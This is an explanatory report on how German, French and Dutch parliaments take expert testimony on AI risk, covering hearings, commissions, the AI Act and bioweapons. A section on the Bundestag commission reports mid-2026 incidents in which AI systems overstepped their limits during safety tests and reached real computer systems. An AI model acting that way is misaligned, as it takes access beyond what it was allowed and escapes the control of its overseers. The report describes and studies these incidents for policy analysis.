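# Expert testimony on AI risk in the German, French and Dutch parliaments

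## How the German, French and Dutch parliaments hear experts

Expert testimony is information and advice that people from outside a parliament give its members in a formal session. In the lower houses of Germany, France and the Netherlands (the Bundestag, the Assemblée nationale and the Tweede Kamer), most of it takes place in committees. A committee is a small group of members from several parties who examine the bills and policy questions in one field before the whole chamber votes. Few of these members specialise in artificial intelligence, so they invite professors, heads of public authorities, company staff and campaigners who do. German members have heard experts on AI in sessions ranging from a study commission in 2018–2020 to hearings in 2026, and French and Dutch members have also held sessions on the subject.

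Members usually want practical answers from such a session. A Bundestag guide to its committees' work gives two examples: whether a bill would solve the problem it is meant for, and whether it is constitutional. Except in Germany's Enquete commissions, experts only advise the members, who make the decisions.

### Testimony, lobbying and party events

German law distinguishes expert testimony from lobbying. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Lobbyregistergesetz* (2021), which set up a public register of lobbyists, defines lobbying as any contact meant to influence decisions of the Bundestag or the government, directly or indirectly. People must register if they do this regularly, do it as a business for others, or make more than 30 such contacts in three months. Taking part in a public committee hearing does not count towards that duty, and neither does answering a member's direct request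 for facts or expertise. A researcher who testifies and then, without being asked, writes to the same members to press for an amendment has begun to lobby, although a single letter would not oblige her to register.

The act exempts members of expert councils set up by the government. These councils advise ministers rather than parliament, and opposition members cannot choose the advisers or question them in public.

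German party events can be confused with committee testimony because parties and committees both use the word "Fachgespräch" for sessions with experts. *Online-Fachgespräch „KI außer Kontrolle?“* (KonstantinNotz, 2026), a post on a Green blog, invited readers to an online Fachgespräch about AI getting out of control, set for 13 October 2026. A Green member of the Bundestag and a Green member of the European Parliament were to discuss AI safety with two legal experts for an hour. In a committee Fachgespräch, the other parties also bring their own experts and ask their own questions.

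### Three kinds of AI risk

Witnesses who speak of "AI risk" can mean quite different things. Everyday harms come from the ordinary use of AI systems, as when a hiring program discriminates against women, an office acts on a wrong output, or an employer replaces staff. Misuse means using AI to do harm on purpose. *Voorstel deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2025), a plan by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer) for a meeting with experts, lists cyberattacks on public institutions and mass disinformation as examples of misuse. Help with biological weapons would be a graver case. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it, whether or not anyone intended this.

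Misuse and loss of control can both cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, and "catastrophic risk" covers the possibility of such harm from either. The distinction matters procedurally because most sessions start from a bill or a set list of questions, and a witness whose kind of risk is missing from it has to find a way to raise it.

### The Bundestag

The Bundestag's most formal setting for hearing experts is the public hearing (öffentliche Anhörung). Section 70 of the rules of procedure, in the version that took effect on 1 November 2025, governs these hearings (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). A committee may hold a hearing on any subject before it. When a quarter of its members demand a hearing on a bill or motion that the chamber has referred to it as lead committee, it must hold one within ten sitting weeks. The opposition can therefore force a hearing that the governing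 majority does not want.

If no bill or motion has been referred to it, a Bundestag committee needs a majority vote to hold a hearing. This requirement could easily keep loss of control over AI off the agenda, since there may be no bill on it. But any parliamentary group (Fraktion, a party's organised bloc in the chamber) can table a motion on the subject, and once the chamber has referred the motion to a committee, a quarter of the committee's members can insist on a hearing.

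The groups also pick the experts. If the committee limits how many people it will hear, each group names a share in proportion to its strength. According to the guide, nominees need no proof of qualifications, and neither the committee nor its chair has a say in the choice. When a petitioner asked the Bundestag to publish the names of rejected experts, it replied that nobody can reject a nominee.

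The Bundestag's public *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) shows in its footnotes who nominated the experts for the hearing of 23 March 2026 on applying the EU's AI regulation. The conservative CDU/CSU nominated three, the Social Democrats two, and the Greens and the Left one each, though an expert may have no tie to the party that nominated her. The committee itself invited the heads of three authorities. The AfD, the far-right opposition party, nominated no one on the list.

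Committees may not normally invite federal or state officials as experts. The ban does not apply to judges or people in research and teaching, so they can invite a professor at a state university.

Before the hearing, the committee should send the experts its questions and may ask each for a written statement (Stellungnahme). Experts have to disclose any financial ties to the subject before they submit a statement or speak. Committees usually put the statements online in advance.

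Some committees let each expert open with a short statement, and others go straight to questions. The groups agree on speaking time among themselves. If they can't, the chair should consider their size and let opposing sides answer each other. In one arrangement the guide describes, each group may ask two questions per round, to at most two experts, and an expert has five minutes for each answer. Experts who are asked nothing in a round do not speak in it. The session is normally streamed live online. Staff then prepare a lightly edited verbatim record, and experts can send in corrections before the chair signs it off.

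The expert discussion (Fachgespräch) has no section in the rules, and committees tend to use it for a subject rather than a bill. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2025) for the research committee's meeting of 5 November 2025 lists a public expert discussion on research security as the first item. Four groups had proposed the five experts, and members had a written statement. The committee then went into closed session to deal with the budget. The expert discussion is the more natural of the two formats for a talk about where AI is heading.

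An Enquete commission gives experts more time than the few minutes they have at a hearing. The Bundestag creates one to prepare decisions on a large and important subject, and must do so if a quarter of its members ask, though according to the guide a broad majority has always backed these commissions in the end. The parliamentary groups try to agree on the members. If they cannot, each group names members in proportion to its strength. Members of parliament and outside experts sit in equal numbers, and the experts can vote. They help to write a report with recommendations, and have to win votes for the wording they want. The report must be ready early enough for the Bundestag to debate it before the next election, and members who reject part of it can add a minority opinion (Sondervotum).

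### The Assemblée nationale and OPECST

French committees also hear experts, often because the rapporteur (the member who prepares the committee's report on a bill) wants their view. Experts ordinarily do not take an oath at these hearings, called *auditions*.

The Assemblée nationale also shares an assessment office for science and technology, OPECST, with the Sénat. Its public hearings look more like a conference. OPECST's *Où va l'IA ?* (2026) gives the programme for the hearing of 2 April 2026, which a deputy and a senator organised. A professor from the office's scientific council gave an introduction, two panels followed, and another professor closed the morning with a talk on a subject of his choice. Each panel had 70 minutes. The second had five speakers, among them an advocate from an AI safety organisation, so there was less than a quarter of an hour per speaker, including the debate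 and questions that viewers sent in online. The Assemblée broadcast the hearing live and kept the video available.

A commission of inquiry (commission d'enquête) is much stricter and, despite its name, has little in common with a German Enquete commission. It is governed by article 6 of ordinance no. 58-1100 of 17 November 1958. The Assemblée nationale explained in a report on one proposed inquiry that such a commission gathers information either on specific facts or on the running of public services and state-owned companies, and that the resolution creating it must define the facts precisely. The subject can still be broad. One inquiry under way in 2026 dealt with France's "structural dependencies" and "systemic vulnerabilities" across the whole digital sector.

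On 12 May 2026 that commission heard Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral AI. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) contains the full record of the session. The chair first asked Mensch and a colleague to declare any public or private interests that might influence their testimony, and both then swore to tell the truth. After Mensch's opening statement, which runs to several pages, the rapporteur asked what it costs to produce a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Mensch answered with the price. After establishing that his customers paid that price, she asked about the cost again. Other members asked questions later.

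According to Blachèr's *Les commissions d'enquête parlementaire*, lying under oath or tampering with a witness carries three to seven years in prison and fines of €45,000 to €100,000 under articles 434-13 to 434-15 of the Penal Code. A 1991 amendment to article 6, in a Sénat text, made ignoring a summons, or refusing to swear or testify, punishable by imprisonment. It excused witnesses only where the Penal Code's rule on professional secrecy applied.

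In return, witnesses have had limited immunity for defamation, insult and contempt since 2008, according to a later bill in the Assemblée nationale. Garrec (2008), who reported on that reform in the Sénat, explained that the immunity does not cover remarks unrelated to the subject of the inquiry. This matters more now that hearings are normally public. In a report for the Paris Bar, Laffont, Potier and colleagues (2026) criticise inquiries for drifting away from their role as a tool of democratic oversight.

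### The Tweede Kamer

A single member of the Tweede Kamer can request a round table (rondetafelgesprek) with a form of about a page, the *Initiatief rondetafelgesprek / hoorzitting*. The form has fields for the aim, a main question and sub-questions, the division into blocks, the number of speakers and the time. Claire Martens-America used it to ask the economic affairs committee for a public round table on making the best use of AI's opportunities. She wanted the round table to take place before a debate on a national AI plan, so that members would hear from the experts first.

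Her plan had three blocks: experts from the public and semi-public sector, experts from companies, and a session on a Dutch "AI hub". Each block was to have three speakers, with fifteen minutes per speaker including members' questions. Each block also had two sub-questions. The six sub-questions were about opportunities, what current policy helps or holds back, and who should do what for the hub, and none was about risk.

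The Dutch form lists sectors but not names, so the member who fills it in shapes the meeting mainly through the questions, whereas a German parliamentary group does so mainly through the people it nominates. Speakers normally submit a position paper beforehand, which the Tweede Kamer puts online with the agenda.

The Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer, has a similar format with firmer limits. For its meeting on digital technology and the rule of law on 26 May 2025, it asked for position papers of no more than two A4 pages and planned 30 minutes of introductions and 40 minutes of questions for each block. It also asked the experts in advance what they wanted to tell a chamber that votes on laws and scrutinises the government, and what could be learned from other countries. According to the Eerste Kamer's edited verbatim record, *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2025), the chair gave each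 of the first three speakers ten minutes and thanked them for papers that had helped the senators prepare. The senate streamed the meeting and finalised the record five weeks later.

### One message in three parliaments

Suppose a researcher, Nora Lindt, tests whether people can still stop advanced AI systems that work on their own. Her one message is that no company should release its most capable models before an outside body has run such tests. An AI company pays for part of her research.

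In Berlin, the Greens nominate her for a hearing on a bill that gives a federal authority powers over AI. The list of experts shows who nominated her, and she discloses the company's money. Members will have to vote on the bill's provisions, so in her written statement she puts her message as a provision that lets the authority demand access to a model and gives it the staff to test it. She also prepares an argument for why loss of control is plausible, but the hearing has no round of opening statements. A Green member asks whether the authority could do the work, and she has five minutes. Her argument about loss of control therefore appears only in her written statement. In an expert discussion she could have opened with it, and on an Enquete commission she would have had to persuade colleagues who think it far-fetched.

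OPECST needs different testimony from Lindt because the audience is mixed and the subject is the state of the technology. She explains what her tests found, how they work and where other researchers disagree, and leaves her call for compulsory testing to a closing remark. Then a viewer asks online whether AI will take over the world, and she has to give a short but true answer.

An expert testifying before a French commission of inquiry should separate what she has measured from what she expects. An honest forecast is hardly false testimony, even if it turns out wrong. But the claim that a certain company hid a failed test is a statement of fact, so she should know it is true. If the inquiry is about France's dependence on foreign suppliers, she also has to show how the hidden test relates to that subject, because she is immune from defamation claims only if it does.

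In The Hague she receives Martens-America's questions, none of which fits what she wants to say. The closest is what could be done better so that the Netherlands can use AI's opportunities. She therefore argues in her position paper that hospitals and banks will hold back from using systems that have not been independently tested. She is making the same demand as before, but now on the grounds of trust and adoption. She mentions loss of control in only two sentences, as the reason the tests must come before release. If no member follows up on those sentences, the public record of her visit will be mostly about adoption.

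An expert speaking to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, would have ten minutes and a question about other countries, so she would describe how one of them tests models and what senators could ask their own government about it. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University similarly adapted her testimony to the chamber at the meeting in May 2025. She told the senators that her list of policies would be incomplete, partly because time was short and partly because initiating legislation is not their job.

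## What experts told the Bundestag about AI risk

A Bundestag Enquete commission studied artificial intelligence from 2018 to 2020. Its full title mentioned AI's economic, social and ecological potential and society's responsibility, but not risk. Two of its members, Lothar Schröder and René Röspel, compiled extracts from the final report (Schröder and Röspel 2020). Schröder was one of the experts and had sat on the national board of the trade union ver.di, and Röspel was a Social Democratic member of parliament. By their count, 19 members of parliament and 19 experts held 94 meetings, some as a full commission and some in project groups. The Bundestag published the report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020 as document 19/23700. Schröder and Röspel chose their extracts with trade unionists in mind, so the collection covers work more fully than other subjects.

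### Who sat on the Enquete commission

The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists the members of the AI commission's six project groups by parliamentary group, as of June 2020. Each project group wrote its own part of the commission's report, with recommendations. Every parliamentary group chaired one project group.

| Parliamentary group | Experts | Project group it chaired |
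|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Susanne Dehmel, Wolfgang Ecker, Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer, Antonio Krüger, Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, Sebastian Wieczorek | Economy |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | Sami Haddadin, Jan Kuhlen, Lena-Sophie Müller, Lothar Schröder | Work, education and research |
| AfD | Boris Hollas, Knut Löschke | Media |
| FDP (liberals) | Aljoscha Burchardt, Andrea Martin | Mobility |
| The Left | Florian Butollo, Katharina Zweig | The state |
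| Greens | Hannah Bast, Stefan Heumann | Health |

The experts had quite different backgrounds. Zweig, Bast and Hollas are computer scientists, Burchardt works on language technology, and Butollo is a sociologist who studies work. Heumann helped run a think tank on technology policy. Dehmel came from Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital companies.

The project groups had full members and deputies. The Left and the Greens gave all their full seats to members of parliament, so their experts, Zweig, Butollo, Bast and Heumann, were only deputies. The FDP gave four of its six full seats to its two experts.

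Most of the groups looked at what AI might do in a particular sector. The mobility group, for example, looked at self-driving cars, trains, aircraft and ships. The group on the state covered internal and external security and IT security as well as public administration, so it was the most natural place to discuss misuse.

### What the commission wrote about everyday harms

The commission concentrated on systems that learn from data how to perform their tasks. People configure such a system initially, but it then keeps adapting. The members noted that people often find its behaviour hard to follow.

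They wanted a single EU strategy for both general and sector-specific risks, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. They recommended limiting requirements to high-risk applications because they did not want to place all AI under suspicion. Transparency requirements would depend on how much was at stake in each use. The same image-recognition program could therefore face strict demands in a hospital and hardly any in a warehouse.

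The commission also stressed that data protection, competition and employment law already applied to AI. Products with learning components had to meet safety requirements, backed by liability rules such as the Product Liability Act. But the members saw gaps in the law, such as the fact that working out people's identities from anonymised data was not a crime, and they suggested examining whether doing so deliberately should be. They also worried that companies with huge stores of data were becoming hard to challenge. Smaller competitors could pool their data, but often did not for fear of breaking competition law.

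The commission concluded that public authorities could not use neural networks for discretionary decisions as long as the networks remained black boxes. German courts must be able to review what the state does. Where an official has discretion, a court needs to know the reasons for the decision, and neural networks could not provide them. An authority could fully automate a decision only where the law expressly allowed it and fixed the result in advance.

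No law covered the harder case, in which an AI system recommends a decision and an official makes it. The commission thought the answer depended on how often officials simply follow the recommendation. If they nearly always do, the recommendation itself begins to affect the citizen and may need a basis in law. A witness with data on how officials behave could have done more to settle this question than one with a legal opinion.

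On work, Schröder compared the commission's positions with 21 demands based on ver.di's and marked each demand green, yellow or red. He marked 15 green, including a ban on autonomous weapons, a compulsory check for dangers before AI is used, and the creation of more jobs than AI destroys. He marked whistleblower protection and state-funded part-time training red. The omission of whistleblower protection also matters for severe risks, because a company's own staff may be the only people who know that a model has failed a safety test. The marks are one member's judgement, though, and he had an interest in showing trade unionists what their side had achieved.

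Jobs came up again in September 2026, when the Bundestag's advisory council on sustainable development held an expert discussion on the future of work. According to the Bundestag's *Experten sehen in Künstlicher Intelligenz keinen „Jobkiller“* (2026), the experts thought AI was changing jobs rather than destroying them, at least for now.

The commission's members often disagreed. They added 71 minority opinions to the report and six replies to them. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), a summary of the economy group's preliminary results, already records one dispute. The group discussed support for start-ups, places to try out ideas quickly, and shared data for AI development. A minority objected that AI did not deserve support as such, and that the state should promote only AI that serves the common good.

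In the SPD-Fraktion's press release *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), Röspel admitted that the commission's members had sometimes quarrelled. Bitkom (2020) praised the commission's report the same day as a reference work of lasting value, but Bitkom was hardly neutral, since its own Dehmel sat on the commission.

### Why the commission set human-level AI aside

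The commission focused on "weak" AI that was already in use or could realistically come into use within a few years. Weak AI usually means systems for limited tasks, as opposed to "strong" AI with the general abilities of a person. The commission's members wrote that they left out more powerful AI because no existing system came anywhere near human abilities, and scientists disagreed about how near AI could ever come. The members considered AI very unlikely to get close in the short or medium term.

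This was a reasonable choice in 2020 for a body that had to advise on legislation. Only 6 percent of German companies used AI that year, according to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020). Members of parliament had many practical questions to answer about existing systems.

The commission used a forecast about human-level AI to decide whether to look at more dangerous systems. But a system does not have to match people at everything to escape their control. It may be enough that it is good at finding weaknesses in computer networks and pursues its task in a way nobody intended.

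*Wenn KI sich verselbständigt* (2026), published on the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's PRIF Blog, describes several incidents in mid-2026 in which AI systems overstepped their limits during safety tests and accessed real computer systems. Developers had trained these systems to work independently and solve problems, and the systems did so in ways nobody had planned or wanted. At a press briefing in August, recorded in the Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), the moderator remarked that even the developers seemed surprised by some of their models' abilities.

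PRIF Blog warns of much greater consequences if systems like those in these incidents were built into critical infrastructure or military decision-making. It also warns that automated attack and defence systems could escalate a conflict between them. So far these are possibilities, and the incidents do not show that AI will cause a catastrophe. But they do show that loss of control was too important to put off until human-level AI seemed close.

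They also show a weakness in regulating only high-risk applications. The systems were still being tested when they reached outside computers, so a rule that applies only once a hospital or an employer uses AI would have come too late.

The commission did pay some attention to control. One of the demands that Schröder marked green was that AI must be transparent and demonstrably controllable at all times. This is easy to agree to for a factory robot with an emergency stop, but nobody yet knows how to prove that an AI system is controllable if it can run programs on other people's computers. An expert on loss of control could have used this demand to ask the commission what would count as proof.

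### The digital committee's hearings

The Bundestag's digital committee discussed generative AI at a hearing in 2023. Its next two hearings on AI were about the EU's AI Act. The one on 15 May 2024 covered the choices the act leaves to member states, and the one on 23 March 2026 covered the German bill to implement it.

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk ones, such as selecting job applicants. It also has rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many products. Companies that make the most capable of these must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include loss of control. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so Germany mainly had to decide which authorities would enforce the other rules, what powers and staff they would have, and how companies could try out products under supervision.

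This limits what witnesses can achieve at a hearing on the German law. A civil rights group can ask for tighter limits on police use of facial recognition, since member states may be stricter than the act here. A business association can ask for a single authority to deal with, and the authorities can ask for enough staff. These requests mostly concern everyday harms or the cost of preventing them. A witness who wants companies to test their most capable models before release has a weaker case, because members can reply that that is a matter for Brussels. She would do better to ask for German experts who can understand such tests and advise the European Commission on them.

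The views of the three authorities invited to the hearing in March 2026 mattered because members were deciding how supervision would work in practice. Hausding (2026) announced in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* that the chamber was due to vote on the bill on 11 June, less than three months after the hearing.

### AI and biological weapons

The Bundestag's research committee held a separate public session on severe misuse of AI on 8 July 2026. It discussed with experts the results of a study of AI and biological weapons by TAB, the Bundestag's office of technology assessment, which the Defence Committee had prompted. The Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) sets out the programme and two questions. The first is whether AI combined with biotechnology could make new biological weapons possible, or make weapons easier to produce and use.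 The second is how governments could reduce the risks without restricting innovation too much.

Karl Lauterbach, the committee's chair, opened the session, and TAB's project leader had ten minutes to present the study. That left 70 minutes for five experts and the discussion. Each expert had a different part of the problem:

- Jasper Götting of SecureBio, an American organisation, spoke on the dangerous knowledge that AI models can give people.
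- Lukas Milles of LMU Munich covered the design of proteins with AI, including who is able to do it.
- Roman Wölfel, who heads the German armed forces' institute of microbiology, dealt with the gap between theory and practice in biological weapons.
- Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio, also based in the United States, presented ways to reduce the risk.
- Una Jakob of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt spoke on international security and preventing the spread of biological weapons.

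The division of subjects reflects why this risk is hard to judge, since neither an expert on language models nor a microbiologist can assess it alone. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs information, a suitable pathogen, the skill to produce it and a way to release it. Even an AI model that gives excellent answers may therefore be of little help to a person who has never worked in a laboratory.

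TAB's *AI and biotechnology* (2026) summarises the study. TAB looked at language models that spread knowledge, biological AI models that can design proteins or pathogens, and robots that automate laboratory work. It found the available research inconclusive on whether AI makes biological weapons significantly easier to produce. TAB thought AI was particularly unlikely to make this significantly easier for individuals without specialist knowledge and laboratory experience.

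That conclusion is less reassuring about trained biologists or a state weapons programme, and better laboratory robots could one day make up for a lack of practical skill. Studies also take time, so they often test models that companies have already replaced. TAB's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, another summary of the study, cautions that nobody can reliably assess how the risk will change and calls for continuous monitoring.

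TAB also discussed several precautions. Companies that make genetic material to order could be required to check every order for dangerous sequences. Developers could restrict access to the most powerful biological AI models according to their risk. Governments could strengthen international controls and prepare better for pandemics.

Members can support the checks on genetic material without first deciding how dangerous AI is, because an attacker may need to order the material whether the plan came from a chatbot or a textbook. Pandemic preparation would also help against natural outbreaks. Restricting access to AI models is harder to justify while the evidence is unsettled, since it could also delay medical research. An expert who proposes genetic material checks or pandemic preparation can therefore win over members who doubt the risk from AI.

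TAB has put documentation of the session online.

### The safety of AI agents

The research committee's sessions also include an expert discussion on the safety of AI in the age of AI agents, listed on the Bundestag page *Fachgespräch* (2026), dated 9 October. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by searching the web, writing a program and running it, without asking a person each time. The topic lets experts address loss of control directly, because it raises the question of what happens when an agent takes a step that nobody approved.

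By late October 2026, the government had acknowledged that the safety of powerful AI needed more research. According to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026), the government said it was building up its ability to analyse and evaluate advanced models independently and supported common safety standards. If it succeeds, members will be able to question officials who have tested the models themselves, and will not have to rely as much on the companies or on outside researchers, who may have less access.

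The Greens then introduced a motion in the Bundestag to strengthen AI safety and limit the risks of powerful systems. *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026) announced a 30-minute first debate for 13 November. The Greens hold well under a quarter of the seats, so they would need members of other groups to join them to force a public hearing on the motion.

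## What experts told the French and Dutch parliaments about AI risk

French members of parliament have heard much of their expert evidence on AI through OPECST, parliament's joint science and technology office. OPECST questioned the heads of a government commission on AI in March 2024, published its own long report that November and held another public hearing in April 2026. In the Netherlands, the Tweede Kamer has heard experts at round tables.

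### The government's AI commission

The French prime minister set up a commission of 15 experts on AI in September 2023. Its co-chairs were Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and the economist Philippe Aghion. The commission heard more than 600 people and gave its report to the president in March 2024. Two weeks later, the co-chairs presented it to OPECST and to a Sénat delegation that studies long-term questions.

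OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), the record of that session, is mostly about jobs and investment. Aghion described a study of French companies in which those that had adopted AI had created more jobs than they had cut, although some jobs in administration and marketing seemed to be disappearing. The study covered only three or four years, and ChatGPT was 16 months old at the time of the session, so the findings were weak evidence about the effects of more capable systems. Aghion expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic boom. The commission wanted the state to invest €5 billion a year for five years, and he warned that the great risk was missing out on AI.

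Aghion also said that AI can improve itself, which he counted as an advantage because it would speed up research and growth. Researchers who study loss of control worry about the same ability, since a system that improves itself could change faster than people can test it, but nobody at the hearing discussed this concern.

Bouverot said that people had noticed some of the harms of social media too late and should not make the same mistake with AI. Members asked about deepfakes, fraud, cyberattacks on local authorities, the energy and water that AI uses, and human supervision in medicine. Nobody raised existential risk. Senator Stéphane Piednoir, OPECST's president, had said at the start that he wanted less science fiction and more action, which may have discouraged people from bringing it up.

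### Whom the authors of the 2024 report heard

The governing bodies of both chambers asked OPECST in July 2023 to study new developments in AI. Four members from different political camps began the work. One lost her seat in the July 2024 election, so the other three, deputy Alexandre Sabatou and senators Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin, signed the report.

In France they heard from computer scientists, a philosopher, public authorities, and companies including Mistral AI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They also travelled to Brussels, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. In Britain they met two officials of the government's AI Safety Institute, and in the United States they met staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly from policy and international affairs.

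At least two of the people heard for the parliamentary report were chosen because of their work on severe AI risks. Siméon Campos is the founder of SaferAI, a French organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, led an international scientific report on AI safety. The parliamentary report describes Bengio's hearing but omits him from its list of people heard. The list includes nobody from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on existential risk, although the parliamentary report discusses the institute's open letters at some length.

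### How the report treated existential risk

In *ChatGPT, et après ?*, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) described a threat to humanity's existence as the last of three steps, each less likely than the one before. The first is artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any mental task a person can do, which they considered possible but not certain. The second is the "singularity", when AI surpasses people altogether.

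The order is correct if each step requires the one before, but it does not show that the last step is unlikely. If, for illustration, general AI had a 60 percent chance of arriving, a 50 percent chance of surpassing people once it arrived, and a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe once it surpassed them, the chance of catastrophe would be 3 percent. That is far below 60 percent, but few governments would accept a 3 percent chance of human extinction from any other technology.

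The chain also leaves out catastrophes that do not require a singularity, such as a terrorist releasing a pathogen with help from an AI model. A separate part on security covers cyberattacks and other malicious uses, so these did not affect the judgment of how likely a catastrophe was.

They were also unsure how soon general AI might come. They wrote that no rational analysis justified predicting it in the short or medium term, but on the next page they called it fairly probable if "scaling laws" held, meaning that models keep improving as developers add computing power and data. Campos had shown them a projection of the computing power of future models up to 2032, but they also cited researchers who expected progress to stall, and press reports that OpenAI's next model was improving less than earlier ones.

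When Narassiguin presented the report in November 2024, she called general AI uncertain and distant, according to OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024). Less than a year and a half later, Piednoir acknowledged that some developments were coming faster than OPECST had imagined.

The authors grouped the experts by temperament, placing Campos among the "techno-pessimists" with the essayist Laurent Alexandre. They argued that such pessimism was sometimes a front for transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology. Their main example was Elon Musk, who warns about AI and also owns a company that makes brain implants. This may be a reason to distrust Musk, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The authors also gave no evidence that Campos supported brain implants.

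Campos's own testimony takes up little space. Apart from the projection, Sabatou and colleagues reported that he was optimistic about AI's short-term benefits, feared for his life in the years ahead, and thought AI would probably cause his death. Their chapter on existential risk contains no policy proposal from him.

Bengio described himself as "agnostic" about general AI and proposed ways to prevent harm. The authors found his position more scientific than that of the techno-pessimists, but objected that it still assumed an existential risk. This objection is a little unfair, because someone who does not know whether a danger is real can still want to prepare for it, and the authors themselves pointed out that nobody in 2017 had foreseen what ChatGPT could do in 2024.

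They were most sympathetic to the "techno-optimists", above all Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, whom they met in New York. LeCun thought that AI was still far from having common sense, understanding the physical world or planning complex tasks, and that the design behind ChatGPT would not bring general AI much closer. They liked this view partly because it suited practical regulation of existing problems. That is a good reason for a parliament to start with those problems, but it isn't evidence that larger ones are unlikely.

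In a passage on how campaigners spread their message, the 2024 report repeats a remark from a 2017 meeting between the computer scientist Stuart Russell and OPECST members working on an earlier report. At the meeting, which was not a public hearing, they discussed an open letter on the dangers of AI that the physicist Stephen Hawking had signed. Russell told them that "we made good use of Stephen Hawking" and that the operation had been a success.

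### What the report recommended

Five of the 18 recommendations were for the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The first was that the summit should stop focusing exclusively on risks and look at AI more broadly, including education and digital sovereignty. Another was to put the UN in charge of the global governance of AI.

For France, they wanted an independent French or European AI industry at every stage, from chips to applications. They wrote that a good AI at home was better than a very good one belonging to others. They also wanted more training, more public research, and a renewal of Confiance.ai, a €3.75 million-a-year programme that had helped manufacturers build trustworthy AI into their processes. None of the recommendations' titles mentions loss of control or tests of the most capable models.

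At the session on the report, Piednoir asked whether the moratorium on AI that Musk had demanded was a good idea. Narassiguin called it completely illusory because any company anywhere could invest in AI. She added that Musk himself was investing heavily to catch up with his competitors. Her first point is a strong objection to a pause by one country or a few companies, but a weaker one to a binding agreement between states. She did not expect such an agreement soon, given the conflicting interests of China and the United States.

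Daniel Salmon, a Green senator, disagreed with the idea that AI's course was inevitable and pointed out that countries had set limits in genetics. He was also uneasy about the first recommendation because it could look like an attempt to hide the risks. He voted for the report anyway, and OPECST adopted it unanimously.

### Where AI is heading: the hearing of April 2026

Eleven members of OPECST attended its public hearing on 2 April 2026. *Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA ? »* (2026), the full record, begins with an introduction by Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of Sorbonne Université and a member of OPECST's scientific council. He said that people cite human control as the safeguard against AI's errors, and asked whether such control would always be possible.

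Sabatou then asked the first panel whether AI's rapid progress would reach a ceiling. He recalled that LeCun had expected researchers to hit a layer of granite, while Bengio had thought general AI could come very soon. No speaker gave him a plain yes or no, but several described how much had changed:

- Patrick Pérez, who runs the research laboratory Kyutai, said that language models had gone from primary school to university level in some fields within a year. AI systems were also helping to train other AI systems.
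- Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national institute for digital research, said that AI had moved from the level of a mathematics student to that of a researcher in a year. Some experienced programmers no longer had time to read the code that AI wrote for them.
- Jean Ponce of the École normale supérieure thought that further progress would need new scientific ideas, and that public research had to supply them because companies do not do long-term research.

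Gerbeau also said that AI agents could automate complex tasks but raised many questions about cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation. He said researchers had made little progress on guarantees for systems that learn from data. The question of how to evaluate models and their safety was still wide open, and France had assigned this work to a new national institute, Inésia.

Laurent Simon, a professor in Bordeaux, said he trusted only what someone had proved. He said code written by AI might be tangled and good only for passing tests, like a beginner's work. To get guarantees, he proposed having a language model translate a question into a formal language and the user check the translation. A proven mathematical method would then work out the answer, and the model would put it into ordinary words. If the model wrote a faulty algorithm, the algorithm would fail the check and the model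 would have to correct it.

This could work for a question such as which medicines are dangerous together. Simon conceded that it would not work for political decisions, and Ponce objected that many of the tasks people give to AI have no provable answer. The philosopher Daniel Andler, who sits on the scientific council, recalled that researchers had tried and failed to describe the world in formal rules fifty years earlier. The same difficulty arises in preventing loss of control. A proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but someone first has to write down exactly what an AI agent must never do.

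Members asked this panel about energy use, teaching, jobs, factual errors by AI and French tools for scientists. None followed up on Gerbeau's mention of loss of control.

### CeSIA's testimony on catastrophic risk

The second panel was about how AI spreads through the economy. Four of its five speakers came from the economy ministry, Inria and two associations that promote AI in business. The fifth was Arthur Grimonpont, head of advocacy at the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an independent French centre for AI safety. His appearance counts as formal testimony on catastrophic risk because OPECST had invited him, the session was public, and his words are in the official record.

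Grimonpont began with a familiar harm. He said social media companies had used simple AI to hold people's attention, which made lies and outrage spread better than careful information. He argued that if such simple systems could damage democracy, more capable ones needed much better safeguards. He then covered four risks he described as systemic under the EU's AI Act: manipulation of information, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the behaviour of the most advanced models themselves.

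According to OPECST's record, when he discussed biological weapons he cited experts who believed that AI had already made a pandemic of artificial origin five times as likely. This was the weakest part of his testimony, because he named no study and the probability of something so rare is very hard to estimate. TAB's study for the Bundestag, presented three months later, was much more cautious.

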